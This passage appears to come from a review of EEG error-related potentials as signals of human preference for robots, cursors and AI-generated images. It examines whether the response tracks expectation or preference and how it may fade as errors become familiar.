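On the larger grid, the brain responses closed 88% of the gap between random movement and perfect knowledge ((90 − 23) / (90 − 14)), even though all the decoder's training data came from the smaller grid. The program could tolerate many misreadings by the decoder because it built up its estimate over a series of jumps.

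#### Expecting and intending

Zander and colleagues describe the program's estimate as a model of the person's expectations and, elsewhere, of their preferences. They connect the two through predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and registers any mismatch. They write that predictions of what will happen "relate closely to what is intended to happen", which would mean that a response to a failed prediction reveals an intention.

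This assumption is plausible for a person's own actions. Someone who reaches for a cup both intends to touch it and expects to. It is less plausible for someone who is watching, because expectation and preference can differ, as they did for the student who expected to fail. It is especially doubtful in the cursor experiment, where the cursor moved at random throughout calibration, so all the available directions were about equally likely. If participants' expectations had followed what they saw, the response should hardly have depended on the angle.

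Zander and colleagues suggest that participants kept predicting the one appropriate move because they had no information to the contrary. But after several hundred random jumps, they had plenty. If they still "predicted" the appropriate move, the prediction was more like a goal than a belief about what the cursor would do. The researchers could have checked by stopping the cursor and asking participants where it would go next, as the shell-game studies did with their player. Without such a check, we cannot tell whether participants still expected the appropriate move or were comparing each jump with their goal.

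The experiment is still better evidence for a response to goals than most robot studies, because bad moves were common in it. But the experimenters chose the goal. Participants had no personal reason to want the cursor in the south-west corner, and their "true" preference was just the location of the red node. They also deliberately judged every calibration jump and reported the judgement, so they knew they were evaluating the cursor even though they were unaware of steering it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same response would occur in someone who had not been asked for an opinion.

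### The same moves with the opposite goal

Another, simpler explanation of the cursor result is that a jump towards a red corner looks different from a jump away from it, and the difference might catch the eye whatever the observer wants. Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation with eight people in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, using one larger grid with only its centre highlighted. They told participants in one condition that the cursor's goal was to reach the centre, and in the other that its goal was to stay away. A jump towards the centre therefore looked the same in both conditions but was appropriate in only one.

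In an abstract in the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference's *NAT19 Programme* (2019), the same team reported that a classifier distinguished jumps towards the centre from jumps away from it. Its accuracy was 83% when the centre was the goal and 71% when the cursor was supposed to avoid the centre. The displays were identical, so visual differences alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

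A mixture of two effects could explain it. Let d be the effect of the direction of the jump as the eye sees it, and g the effect of whether the jump suits the goal. The difference between the responses to the two kinds of jump is then:

**centre to be reached: d + g**

**centre to be avoided: d − g**

If d and g have the same sign, they add up in the first condition and partly cancel in the second, which makes the responses harder to tell apart. This is a simplification, because the two effects may come from different parts of the brain. Participants may also have found the "stay away" instruction harder to follow and paid less attention to the cursor.

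The location of the activity is more informative than the classification accuracy. Most of the signals used in the classification came from the visual cortex, and these depended on the direction of the jump but not on the goal. A smaller set from the frontal cortex showed later differences, both between the two directions and between the two goals. Krol and colleagues conclude that both salience and valence play a role. The clearest sign of valence would be a frontal response that reversed when the goal did, so that approaching the centre in one condition resembled leaving it in the other. In their abstract, Krol and colleagues report differences between conditions, which is weaker evidence, and add that some of the effects are hard to explain.

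The experiment also did not control for "salience" in the abstract's sense of surprise or expectancy, because the researchers held only the picture constant. A person told that a cursor is trying to reach the centre will probably expect it to go there, and a person told that it is trying to stay away will probably expect the opposite. The instruction therefore probably changed which jumps participants expected as well as which ones were good. Paying participants whenever the cursor failed to reach the centre would separate the jumps they wanted from the jumps they expected, much like the paid version of the shell game suggested earlier.

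*The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the final report on this project published by the German research funder DFG, states that the work decoded "subjective value judgements" without people being aware of it. That phrase is too strong for judgements about whether a cursor's movements matched an instruction. Krol and three colleagues returned to the modified task at the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference (2022), where they reported a third influence, serial dependency, which usually means that the response to one event depends partly on the events before it. Observers could produce such a pattern by forming expectations from the cursor's recent jumps.

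### How close to the glass is too close

In both cursor experiments, everyone who received the same instruction had the same goal. Iwane, Halvagal and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals* that earlier engineering work shared this limitation, because it applied one objective criterion to all participants. They asked people to judge how a robot arm avoided an obstacle and found that ErrPs also occur when people apply their own criteria. Members of the same group then studied the task in more detail.

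In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm move across a table, past a wine glass. For each trip, the program randomly set how far the arm stayed from the glass and how early it began to swerve. Participants pushed a joystick to start the arm and released the joystick if the path looked wrong, which made the arm change course to avoid the glass. They rejected about a quarter of the paths. The rejection rate showed no trend during calibration, so their standards seem to have held steady.

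The researchers call the trigger "error expectation", because the response occurred when the person saw that something was about to go wrong. The one-step formula from earlier cannot describe this, since nothing good or bad has happened yet. A small extension can:

**signal = V after − V before**

The two values of V are the person's expectations just before and just after seeing where the arm is heading. Suppose an observer expects 0.5 as the arm sets off and −0.5 once it turns towards the glass. The signal is then −1, even though the glass is still standing. A signed prediction error would therefore produce a response at the moment participants released the joystick, and that response need not measure their preferences in any further sense.

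#### Learning each person's route

Batzianoulis and colleagues gave each path a weight of 1 − p, where p was the decoder's probability of an ErrP. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, to infer which region around the glass the person found acceptable. The arm began to plan its own paths after three to five examples.

People then corrected the arm much less often. In the first experiment, eight participants had corrected 60 of 224 paths before learning and corrected 9 of 336 afterwards. In the second, five others used the arm to move objects around several obstacles, and the number of corrected paths fell from 41 of 192 to 24 of 320. The method worked even though the decoder was unreliable. Its accuracy was 83% when it was given the moment of the recording to examine, but 70% when it monitored the arm's movement continuously.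 In one case the decoder gave a high weight to a path that the participant had corrected, but the algorithm still stayed close to the paths that the participant had accepted.

An arm that kept further from the glass would please almost everyone, so fewer corrections do not show that the arm had learned anything personal. There were some signs of individuality. One participant's learned paths consistently ran closer to the glass than another's, and the settings learned for each person were more similar to the ones that person had accepted than to the ones they had corrected. But the decisive test is whether a person's brain responses predict their own judgements better than they predict other people's.

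#### One person's standard or everyone's

Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023), in *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, made that comparison with 17 people. They reanalysed data from the 2021 project, so the two studies are not independent evidence. They described each path by two numbers, how far the arm travelled and how close it came to the glass. For each person, they fitted a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable paths, once from the person's joystick releases and once from the decoder's output. They used the boundary to predict the joystick releases of the same person and of the others.

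| Boundary fitted to | Accuracy for the same person | Accuracy for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick releases | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Decoder output | 89.9% | 88.1% |

The second row contains the evidence that the brain response follows a personal standard. A boundary based on someone's brain responses predicted that person's judgements slightly better than it predicted other people's. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02) but less than two percentage points. Participants rejected 27% of paths on average, so calling every path acceptable, without using any brain data, would be right about 73% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement on that figure comes from the participants' shared standard that the arm should not go too near the glass.

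The joystick row shows that even a person's own releases predicted their judgements only 2.5 points better than they predicted other people's. There were therefore only small individual differences for the decoder to detect, and it recovered most of them. A task on which people disagreed more would be a much better test.

Iwane and colleagues attribute the individual differences to how much weight each participant gave to energy efficiency, measured by the distance the arm travels, and comfort, measured by its clearance from the glass. The data don't require this interpretation, because passing closer to the glass also shortens the route, and either measure alone predicted at least 90% of the joystick responses. The participants may have differed only in how close to the glass they would accept the arm passing.

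#### What the joystick measured

Both studies used the joystick to measure participants' "true" preferences. The experimenters warned participants about possible collisions and told them to release the joystick when they perceived an undesirable path, meaning one that risked hitting the glass. Participants therefore had to judge how likely a collision was as well as how much they minded one. Two people who would be equally sorry to see the glass break may release the joystick at different distances because one trusts the robot more or sees depth better from where she is sitting. Iwane and colleagues describe the participant who rejected the most paths as risk-averse and the one who rejected the fewest as risk-prone, but a high rejection rate could reflect either a strong dislike of collisions or a belief that they are likely.

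The studies held one part of expectation constant. Everyone's paths came from the same random distribution, so a response that depended only on how unusual a path was should have followed the same boundary in everyone. But the experimenters did not ask participants how likely they thought a collision was, which they could have done during the experiment. They could also have demonstrated that a close path never touches the glass, then checked who still rejected it. Those participants would be expressing a preference that a fear of collisions could not explain.

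Releasing the joystick was a further complication because it involved a movement and changed both the arm's path and the sound of its motors. None of this happened on accepted paths. Batzianoulis and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment in which an operator held the joystick and never released it, while participants reported their opinion after each path. The average brain responses did not differ significantly from those of the same participants when they used the joystick themselves. With only seven people, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the waves after bad paths had very similar shapes. The result also bears on the suggestion from the piano experiments that the response reflects a need to correct one's own movement, because these participants showed the response even though they could not correct the arm.

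### Rating a robot continuously

Releasing a joystick gives only a yes or no, whereas Fiederer, Völker and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*, wanted to measure how good or bad a robot's behaviour seemed at each moment. A robot arm simulated picking up an object and bringing it to a seated person. On some trips it stopped out of reach or moved its hand above and behind the person's head. The person rated the behaviour throughout by turning a thumbstick along an arc from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They always had to push the stick to its limit, so that good and bad ratings would take about the same effort and the movement would affect the EEG as little as possible.

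The experimenters asked for a general judgement of quality without defining it, so these ratings are closer to a personal standard than to a judgement about collisions. The three participants used the scale differently. While the hand was grasping the object, the participant who had never worked with robots gave an average rating of 0.00, and the most experienced participant gave 0.84. All three disliked having the hand over their heads.

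Brain activity predicted the ratings poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings reached only 0.320 when the program used EEG or signals from the heart and breathing, but up to 0.869 when it used the position of the robot's hand. Three people are too few for firm conclusions, and the dry electrodes and noisy surroundings put the EEG at a disadvantage. Still, the result agrees with the wine-glass study, where a person's joystick releases gave a slightly better boundary than the decoder's output. Brain responses are most useful when people can't rate a robot's movements by hand. When they can rate some of them, a program can learn their standard from those ratings and the robot's position.

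The novice rated the grasping position and the correct final position lower as the session went on, while the other two participants' ratings changed less. With only one novice, it is impossible to tell whether her preferences, her expectations or her patience had changed. The study also did not separate expectation from preference, because participants did not know the robot's path in advance, and a hand that disappears behind one's head is both unpleasant and odd.

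### Statements that may be false

In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) used the link between surprise and preference. Participants watched two videos of a robot arm taking different paths to the same place. A sentence then appeared on the screen saying that path 1 was better than path 2, or the reverse. The sentence was right about half the time. At least two seconds later, participants pressed a button if they agreed with it.

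Suppose a participant thinks that path 2 was better and reads a sentence saying that path 1 was. The sentence conflicts with the judgement she has just made, and her brain responds to the conflict. If the decoder classifies her response as "false", the computer can use the sentence it displayed to infer that she favours path 2. If the sentence had said that path 2 was better, the same preference would have produced a "true" response and the same inference. The decoder therefore only has to detect whether she agrees with the sentence.

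True and false sentences were equally common, so the decoder could not succeed by detecting the rarer kind, as a decoder could in most of the robot studies. The method also does not require the response to register anything as good or bad. The reader loses nothing when a sentence is false, and the same procedure could presumably establish whether she thinks that Lisbon is in Spain. Even if the response reflected only surprise, the method could still recover preferences, provided that a mismatch with the reader's own judgement counts as surprising.

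#### How well the statements worked

Eleven people each made 144 comparisons. The average responses to true and false sentences were similar for about 300 milliseconds. At about 400 milliseconds, a second positive wave appeared, but only for false sentences. This is quick for reading a whole sentence, but the wording hardly varied, so participants could probably just check which path number came first.

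| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| EEG while watching the videos | 63.2% |
| EEG after the sentence | 75.8% |
| Both together | 77.9% |
| Button press | 92.5% |

The first row is the closest to an ordinary neural reward, since the person only has to watch, but it is also the weakest. Kolkhorst and colleagues could not know when a viewer would make up her mind, so they used two seconds from the middle of each video. Using the beginning or the end instead reduced accuracy to 53% or 59%. The sentence helps because it gives a definite moment to look for a response.

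Kolkhorst and colleagues also combined the comparisons into rankings of the paths and scored the quality of the top choice from 0 to 1. Their ranking method gave more weight to comparisons when the decoder was more confident, which helped only EEG because button presses came with no measure of confidence. EEG scored 0.82 with this weighting and 0.75 without it, while the buttons scored 0.81. With a different method that used the shapes of the paths, EEG scored 0.79 and the buttons 0.87.

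Participants were again given a standard to apply instead of using their own. Before each set of comparisons, the experimenters showed them a reference path and asked them to judge other paths by how well they matched it, so the right answer to every comparison could be calculated from the geometry. Participants said the reference agreed with their personal preference in 78% of the tasks. In the other tasks, the brain response could have followed either the instruction or the person's own taste, so comparing the two kinds of task would directly test which one the signal follows.

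The procedure also loses much of the convenience that made involuntary signals attractive. The person has to watch pairs of paths and read a sentence about each pair, and nine comparisons took about seven minutes. Pressing a button is quicker and more accurate for anyone who can do it, but the method could be worth the time for someone who is paralysed.

### Satisfaction with generated images

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) tested whether EEG could identify people's ratings of AI-generated images. Ten people completed 130 trials each. In each trial, a written prompt appeared for five seconds, then the prompt and an image appeared together for three, and the person rated the image as satisfactory or not. The best decoder, a network that other researchers had pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings,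 identified the rating with 80.7% accuracy. The researchers balanced the two ratings, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

Here the "true" preference was the participant's own verdict, not an experimenter's prior decision about which images were good. But the participants did not write the prompts, and reading a prompt creates an expectation. One prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins. Someone who has just read it expects ten objects, so an image with the wrong number is both unsatisfactory and unexpected. Some of the prompts tested matters of taste, where preference and expectation could differ, but the researchers did not ask participants what they expected to see. Testing the decoder on attractive images that ignore the prompt, or ugly ones that follow it exactly, would show whether it detects dissatisfaction or violated expectations.

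Like the cursor's jumps, the images also differed in appearance. Electrodes near the visual areas were among the most informative. When the researchers removed the frontal electrodes, which contributed the most, accuracy fell only to 75.9%. A decoder might therefore do fairly well by recognising the brain's response to a garbled picture. Testing it only on images that some participants liked and others disliked would rule this out, because the same images would receive both verdicts.

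Participants rated each image twice in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues discarded the trials in which the two ratings disagreed, reasoning that an undecided person is unlikely to produce a clear signal. That is sensible when training a decoder, but it means that the 80.7% accuracy applies only to images that people rated consistently. Accuracy would probably be lower for borderline images, for which the designer of a personal assistant would most like to know what the user thinks.

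The signal also differs somewhat from the quick response that the other studies examined. The decoder used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, a window that Zhang and colleagues chose to exclude hand movement. It did best between two seconds and one second before the press. During part of this window, the person was inspecting the image and reaching a decision, so the decoder may have detected a deliberate judgement in progress.

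Finally, the researchers connected the decoder to seven image generators. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied the viewer rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92%. The EEG signal was used only to trigger another attempt, and the language model determined what to change. The reported comparison is with the first attempt, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting alone. A fairer baseline would give the language model the same number of rewrites without any brain signal.

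## What happens to the signal when behaviour becomes familiar

Most participants in the experiments so far spent an hour or two with a machine whose mistakes were fairly new to them. Someone who lives with a robot may see the same mistake every day. Suppose a kitchen robot keeps putting its owner's cups on a high shelf that she can't easily reach. Her brain responds strongly on the first day and hardly at all a few weeks later. A robot that learns from this response would then get almost no signal to stop, whether or not she still minds.

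### Four reasons for a response to weaken

One explanation is habituation, a basic form of learning. According to Pinto, Vogel and colleagues, researchers infer habituation when a response to a repeated stimulus shrinks and changes in the senses or muscles don't explain the decline. The owner's brain may have stopped reacting to cups on the high shelf, much as people stop noticing a ticking clock.

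She may also have come to expect the high shelf, so the robot's choice no longer contradicts her prediction. She may be tired or have stopped watching. Or she may have changed her mind, perhaps because the high shelf keeps the cups away from her toddler. The robot should carry on only in this last case.

The weakened response could look much the same in all four cases, but other observations could help to separate them.

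| Cause | Response to an unrelated event, such as an odd sound | Response to the next cup on the high shelf, after news of a repair | Shelf she chooses when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Normal | Still weak | Low |
| Updated expectations | Normal | Strong again | Low |
| Fatigue or lost attention | Weak | Weak, unless the news regains her attention | Low |
| Change of preference | Normal | Weak | High |

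These predictions are idealised, and two or more causes could operate at once. The last row also assumes that the response is a signed prediction error. If the response depends only on surprise, the news of a repair would make the high shelf surprising again even though she now likes it. Her choice is therefore the only observation in the table that identifies a change of preference whichever account of the signal is correct.

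A night's rest would be less informative, because habituation and tiredness both usually wear off after a break. Her expectations should last overnight, so a response that is still weak in the morning would point to those expectations or to a change of preference.

### How quickly expectations can remove the signal

The one-step formula subtracts what a person expected (V) from what she got (r). Let a cup on the high shelf be worth −1 to the owner, let her start with an expectation of 0, and let each exposure close 20% of the gap between expectation and outcome:

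**new V = V + 0.2 × (r − V)**

The first misplaced cup gives a signal of −1 and lowers her expectation to −0.2. The second gives −0.8 and lowers it to −0.36, and the third gives −0.64. Each signal is 80% of the one before, so after n exposures the next signal is −(0.8)ⁿ.

| Exposures so far | Expectation | Signal if the robot uses the high shelf (worth −1) | Signal if it uses the low shelf (worth 0) |
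|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −0.89 | −0.11 | 0.89 |

After ten exposures the signal has lost almost nine tenths of its size, although the high shelf is worth −1 in every row. The 20% is only an illustration. If each exposure closed 5% of the gap, the same drop would take more than forty exposures.

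In the last column, the signal from the low shelf grows as the signal from the high shelf fades. Someone who has come to expect a mistake should respond when it doesn't happen, which habituation alone would not predict. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory, found that about 43% of the people who used the robot repeatedly reacted when an earlier error did not recur. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. People also reacted within a single visit, at the point where the robot had gone wrong on the previous order. The study measured behaviour, not brain activity, but the smile suggests that the person had come to expect failure and still disliked it.

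If the robot instead misplaces one cup in five at random, the owner's expectation settles at about −0.2, and every misplaced cup still produces a signal of about −0.8, however long she has owned the robot. Her expectations remove the signal only when she can predict each mistake. Most ErrP experiments use random mistakes, so they test a much milder kind of familiarity than an owner has with a robot whose mistakes are predictable.

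### Changing how often errors occur

Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, asked five people to steer a cursor to a target two or three steps away by pressing keys. The program moved the cursor the wrong way on 20% of steps, and on 50% in a further series of experiments. The difference between the EEG responses to wrong and correct moves had the same peaks at the same times at both error rates, but the peaks were slightly smaller at 50%. The paper also describes amplitude as "directly proportional to the error rate", which contradicts this result and is presumably a slip. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite one other experiment with frequent errors, by Chavarriaga and Millán, in which people only watched the machine.

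The accounts of the signal make different predictions about this curve. In the calculations below, an error is worth −1 and a correct move is worth 0.

| Error rate | Signed signal: error, correct | Difference | Unsigned signal: error, correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.8, 0.2 | −1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | −0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

If the response were a signed prediction error, the curve shouldn't shrink, because the expectation is the same for both kinds of move and cancels out in the subtraction, whereas a response to surprise alone should make the curve disappear. The slight reduction that Ferrez and Millán found is closer to the signed prediction. But their five participants never reported their expectations and may have kept expecting the cursor to follow their commands, so the result can't settle the matter.

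The arithmetic also shows that a difference curve can hide a fading response. A signed response to errors could almost vanish while the curve kept its full height, because correct moves would now produce a large response in the opposite direction. The fading does affect a decoder, since it classifies one response at a time. Suppose an engineer calibrates it with 20% errors and puts the boundary at −0.3, halfway between −0.8 and 0.2. After ten exposures to the high shelf, the owner's signal of −0.11 falls on the "correct" side.

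In *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials and their consequences for classification*, Abu-Alqumsan, Kapeller and colleagues recorded brain activity while people used an interface that guessed which number in a grid they were attending to. It guessed wrong on about half the trials or more for most participants, and on 75% for one. Decoders could still usually tell wrong guesses from right ones. However, the two kinds of guess also looked different. In one task, the right number always had three digits and the wrong ones had fewer. In the other, when the interface guessed wrong, it lit up a place where the person wasn't looking. A decoder could have used either difference without detecting any response to error.

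### Fading and growth with practice

The 2021 shell-game study comes closest to connecting a drift in expectations with the brain response. Albrecht and Bellebaum found that observers with low trait empathy, the general tendency to share and understand other people's feelings, gradually lost their expectations about the tricked player, and by the end of the session observers with more empathy had stronger expectations. The estimates that predicted the size of the brain wave included this drift, so an observer whose expectations had weakened should also have responded less to a surprising choice. The low-empathy observers may have learned that the trick was a poor guide to the player's choices, or they may have stopped working out what he could see, in which case the change in their expectations reflected a loss of attention.

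Visible reactions to robots also weaken with repetition. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), one participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the robot after its first error, but only smiled and said "ok" after its fourth. The study describes this as habituation, but it also reports that participants seemed less surprised each time, which is equally consistent with updated expectations.

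Dislike can persist as surprise fades. *Calling for Backup* (2026) examined children's reactions to a robot that repeatedly failed to understand them. Confusion dominated after the first failure, and frustration peaked by the third. A brain signal that tracked surprise might well have weakened as the children became more frustrated. The study did not record brain activity, so this is a guess, but repeating it with EEG would be a good test.

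Brain responses can shrink within an hour. In *An auditory brain-computer interface to detect changes in sound pressure level*, the average response to target sounds in sessions with two targets fell from 9.9 microvolts in the first half to 4.0 in the second. With one target, it fell from 11.6 to 8.8, which was not statistically significant. Comparing two halves of a session can't separate habituation from fatigue, and the study measured responses to target sounds rather than to errors.

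Studies of error responses have found changes in timing more readily than in size. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (2025) reports that the negative wave after an error arrived earlier as the experiment went on, while its height did not change. The paper attributes this to habituation rather than fatigue, because Xiao and colleagues had found that fatigue affected the wave's height but not its timing. But habituation usually means a smaller response, so "practice" seems a better name for a faster response of the same size. *Electrophysiological correlates of motor sequence learning* describes the same pattern for people's own errors. The wave came earlier in the last four blocks of training than in the first four, with no significant change in height.

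Repetition alone evidently does not make the signal disappear, and practice can even enlarge it. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2025), in *Brain computer interface training fosters perceptual skills to detect errors*, gave people feedback based on their own error responses while they learned to notice small mismatches between their movements and what they saw. A late positive wave associated with awareness of errors grew over the five days of training, according to Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*, and participants became better at detecting small errors. However, the participants were trying to become more sensitive to mistakes, whereas the owner of a kitchen robot is probably trying to ignore them.

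### Stability over months

The best evidence that the signal does not fade comes from decoders that still work weeks or months after calibration. In Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán (2007), *To Err Is Human*, three people watched a cursor they could not control. Seven weeks later, a decoder trained in one session recognised 59 to 74% of errors and 84 to 92% of correct moves. Ferrez and Millán recorded their five participants again after about three months, and the first day's decoder recognised about 79% of errors and 84% of correct moves. Chavarriaga and Millán (2010), in *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found the signals stable over periods from 50 to more than 600 days.

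In a larger study, *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) recorded 16 people three times, with average gaps of 46 and 30 days. Participants steered a cursor with a joystick, and on 30% of trials the program rotated the cursor's direction. Within the first session, a decoder given the moment to examine distinguished errors from correct trials with 87% accuracy, averaged over the two types. A decoder trained on that session scored 89% in the second, and one trained on both sessions scored 89% in the third. Participants took about as long to start moving at the end of a session as at the beginning, which suggests that they stayed engaged.

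In a study by Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues, five participants repeated at least one task on another day, and their average waveforms kept much the same shape. But when a decoder trained on an earlier recording classified a later one, its score fell by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). That is a large drop, since decoders trained and tested on the same day averaged only 0.25 to 0.39, depending on the task. The response itself may not have weakened, because EEG recordings vary from day to day for many other reasons.

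These studies show that an error response can last, but they are poor tests of what happens when a particular error becomes familiar. Their errors were random, so the calculation above predicts a lasting signal of about −0.8 with 20% errors and −0.7 with 30%. Iwane and colleagues varied the size of the rotation to prevent people from adapting to it. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025) removed a moving bar at the crucial stage because it might have let participants anticipate a failure. These choices make sense for recording a clear response, but a home robot's errors will not be varied to keep them unexpected.

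The long gaps between sessions create another difficulty, because they give a habituated response time to recover, which a daily annoyance would not. Studies of presentation speed provide some evidence against habituation. Habituation is usually stronger when a stimulus repeats quickly, but Iwane, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2016) cite studies in which ErrPs did not change significantly with the rate of presentation.

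Responses to other kinds of surprising event can shrink between tests held two months apart. *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program* reports on more than 500 people, most at high risk of psychosis, who completed the same tests twice over that interval. Several responses to rare sounds and images were smaller the second time, although the response to novel sounds was not. The P300 to rare targets changed little during the first session but declined during the second. These tests did not involve unwanted behaviour, so they don't show whether responses to it would also shrink.

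#### Errors at predicted states

In Iwane, Iturrate and Chavarriaga (2021), *Invariability of EEG error-related potentials during continuous feedback protocols*, people watched a cursor move by itself towards a target and occasionally go wrong, at either "predicted" or "unpredicted" states. The brain response came later at unpredicted states, and decoders trained on one kind of error recognised the other with only a slight loss of accuracy.

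This does not necessarily show that the response survives when people expect the error, because a predicted state may only be a place or moment at which an error could happen. A passenger who knows that the driver must turn at the next junction can predict when a mistake might occur without expecting one. If the driver gets one junction in five wrong, the passenger's expectation there is −0.2 and a wrong turn still gives a signal of −0.8. The earlier response fits this interpretation, because the passenger knows when to look. A test of the response to expected errors would need the cursor to go wrong at the same junction nearly every time.

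### When the person and the robot both adapt

A person who lives with a robot will also learn to understand it. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, studied this with a guessing game. A small humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects and then moved its gaze between the objects and the player. The player guessed the object, and the robot revealed the answer. A decoder then classified the player's brain response as indicating a match or a mismatch with her guess, and the program made the robot's recent gaze movements more likely in later rounds after a decoded match and less likely after a decoded mismatch.

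The robot began each run of 50 rounds by looking around at random, so players could only guess. The median accuracy of 13 players rose from about 33% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the run. In many successful runs, the robot ended up staring at the chosen object, much as it had during calibration. In about as many, it looked back and forth between the object and the player, as if nodding. Nobody had programmed the nodding, and players had not seen it before.

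Players accepted the nodding because they had learned what it meant, which doesn't show that they liked it. The brain response depended on whether they had guessed the object, and a player's guesses could improve because she adapted to the robot or because the robot adapted to her. The distinction hardly matters in this game, where the robot's purpose was to be easy to read, but it matters a great deal for the kitchen robot. Its owner can know that it will put her cups on the high shelf and still want them on the low one.

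The game also shows how familiarity can strengthen a response to errors. Ehrlich and Cheng (2019), in *A computational model of human decision making and learning*, calculated the player's prediction error as the outcome (1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one) minus her confidence in the guess. If she is one-third sure and guesses wrong, her prediction error is −0.33. Once she knows the robot well enough to be 90% sure, a wrong guess gives −0.9. So as she gets to know a robot, its rare lapses should become more noticeable if it is reliable, while a bad habit should become less noticeable. The model correctly predicted about 70% of players' guesses, but Ehrlich and Cheng did not fit it to their brain responses. Their simulated decoder was also equally accurate at every level of player confidence, so the simulation leaves out any effect of a fading brain response on the decoder.

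In the real game, decoding accuracy fell from 84% in the first run to 77% in the second, then returned to 84% in the fourth. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that players lost interest when the second run repeated the first, and regained it after a third run with a slightly different procedure. This is plausible, but habituation could also explain the pattern, because a change of procedure can restore a habituated response. Playing occasional unrelated sounds would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because a bored player should also respond less to those sounds.

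Each run lasted only six to eight minutes, and Ehrlich and Cheng call for longer studies. No published study appears to have followed ErrPs over weeks of living with one agent. The multi-session experiments did almost the reverse, bringing people back to a laboratory after weeks away from the machine. A suitable study would place a robot in people's homes, with one unwanted habit and some random errors. Every few days, researchers would record responses to both and ask participants what they expected the robot to do and what they wanted it to do. If the response to the habit faded while the response to random errors and the stated preferences held steady, fatigue and a change of mind would be unlikely explanations. Announcing a repair and then letting the habit return would help to show whether habituation or expectation had caused the fading.

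## What can be inferred from the signal and what an agent trained on it would learn

A brain response that depends on expectations could still reveal what a person wants, provided an engineer can find out what she expected and allow for it. The one-step formula rearranges to:

**r = signal + V**

After ten misplaced cups, the kitchen robot's owner expects −0.89, so her brain produces a signal of only −0.11. Adding the two gives −1, the unchanged value she places on the high shelf, so the faded signal can still reveal her preference. But this requires knowing the signal's sign and measuring her expectation, V, separately. A decoder trained to sort "error" from "correct" doesn't measure V and may not capture the sign.

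### Recovering what an outcome was worth

As the exam example showed, an unsigned signal can't distinguish a very good outcome from a very bad one, even when the expectation is known. If the expectation is unknown, even a signed signal doesn't show whether the outcome was good or bad. A signal of −0.5 could come from a student who expected the top grade (1) and got a good one (0.5), or from a student who expected a poor grade (−0.5) and failed (−1).

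Researchers can ask people what they expect, as the shell-game studies did, but the answers are usually probabilities and not values. Let G be the worth of a good outcome, B the worth of a bad one and q the probability the person gives to the good one. Her expectation is then qG + (1 − q)B, so:

**signal after the good outcome = (1 − q)(G − B)**

**signal after the bad outcome = −q(G − B)**

If she says one outcome has an 80% chance, and the signals are 0.4 for that outcome and −1.6 for the other, the first is worth 2 more to her than the second. Their values could be 1 and −1, or 11 and 9, but the difference is enough to rank them, which is all a preference requires. Comparing them with outcomes in a different situation requires a link, such as an outcome that sometimes occurs in both. Because an outcome that is certain produces no signal, a robot that always uses the high shelf can learn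 nothing about what its owner prefers. It would have to try the low shelf occasionally.

With an unsigned signal, the two equations give only the size of G − B. An owner who hates the high shelf and one who loves it would produce identical recordings if their expectations were the same, so collecting more recordings would not help distinguish them.

#### Testing whether a response behaves like a prediction error

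Before using the formula, a researcher should check that the response behaves like r − V. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) describes three tests for a signed prediction error. When expectations are the same, a better outcome should give a higher signal. When the outcome is the same, the signal should be higher for people who expected worse. A fully predicted outcome should give no signal, whether good or bad.

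They applied the first two tests to skin conductance, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing in people who sometimes received an electric shock. The data came from 264 people in eight earlier experiments and 29 in a new one, where the chance of a shock was 20, 50 or 80%. None of the responses behaved like a signed or an unsigned prediction error. These responses are also largely involuntary, so a response can be involuntary and still be hard to interpret.

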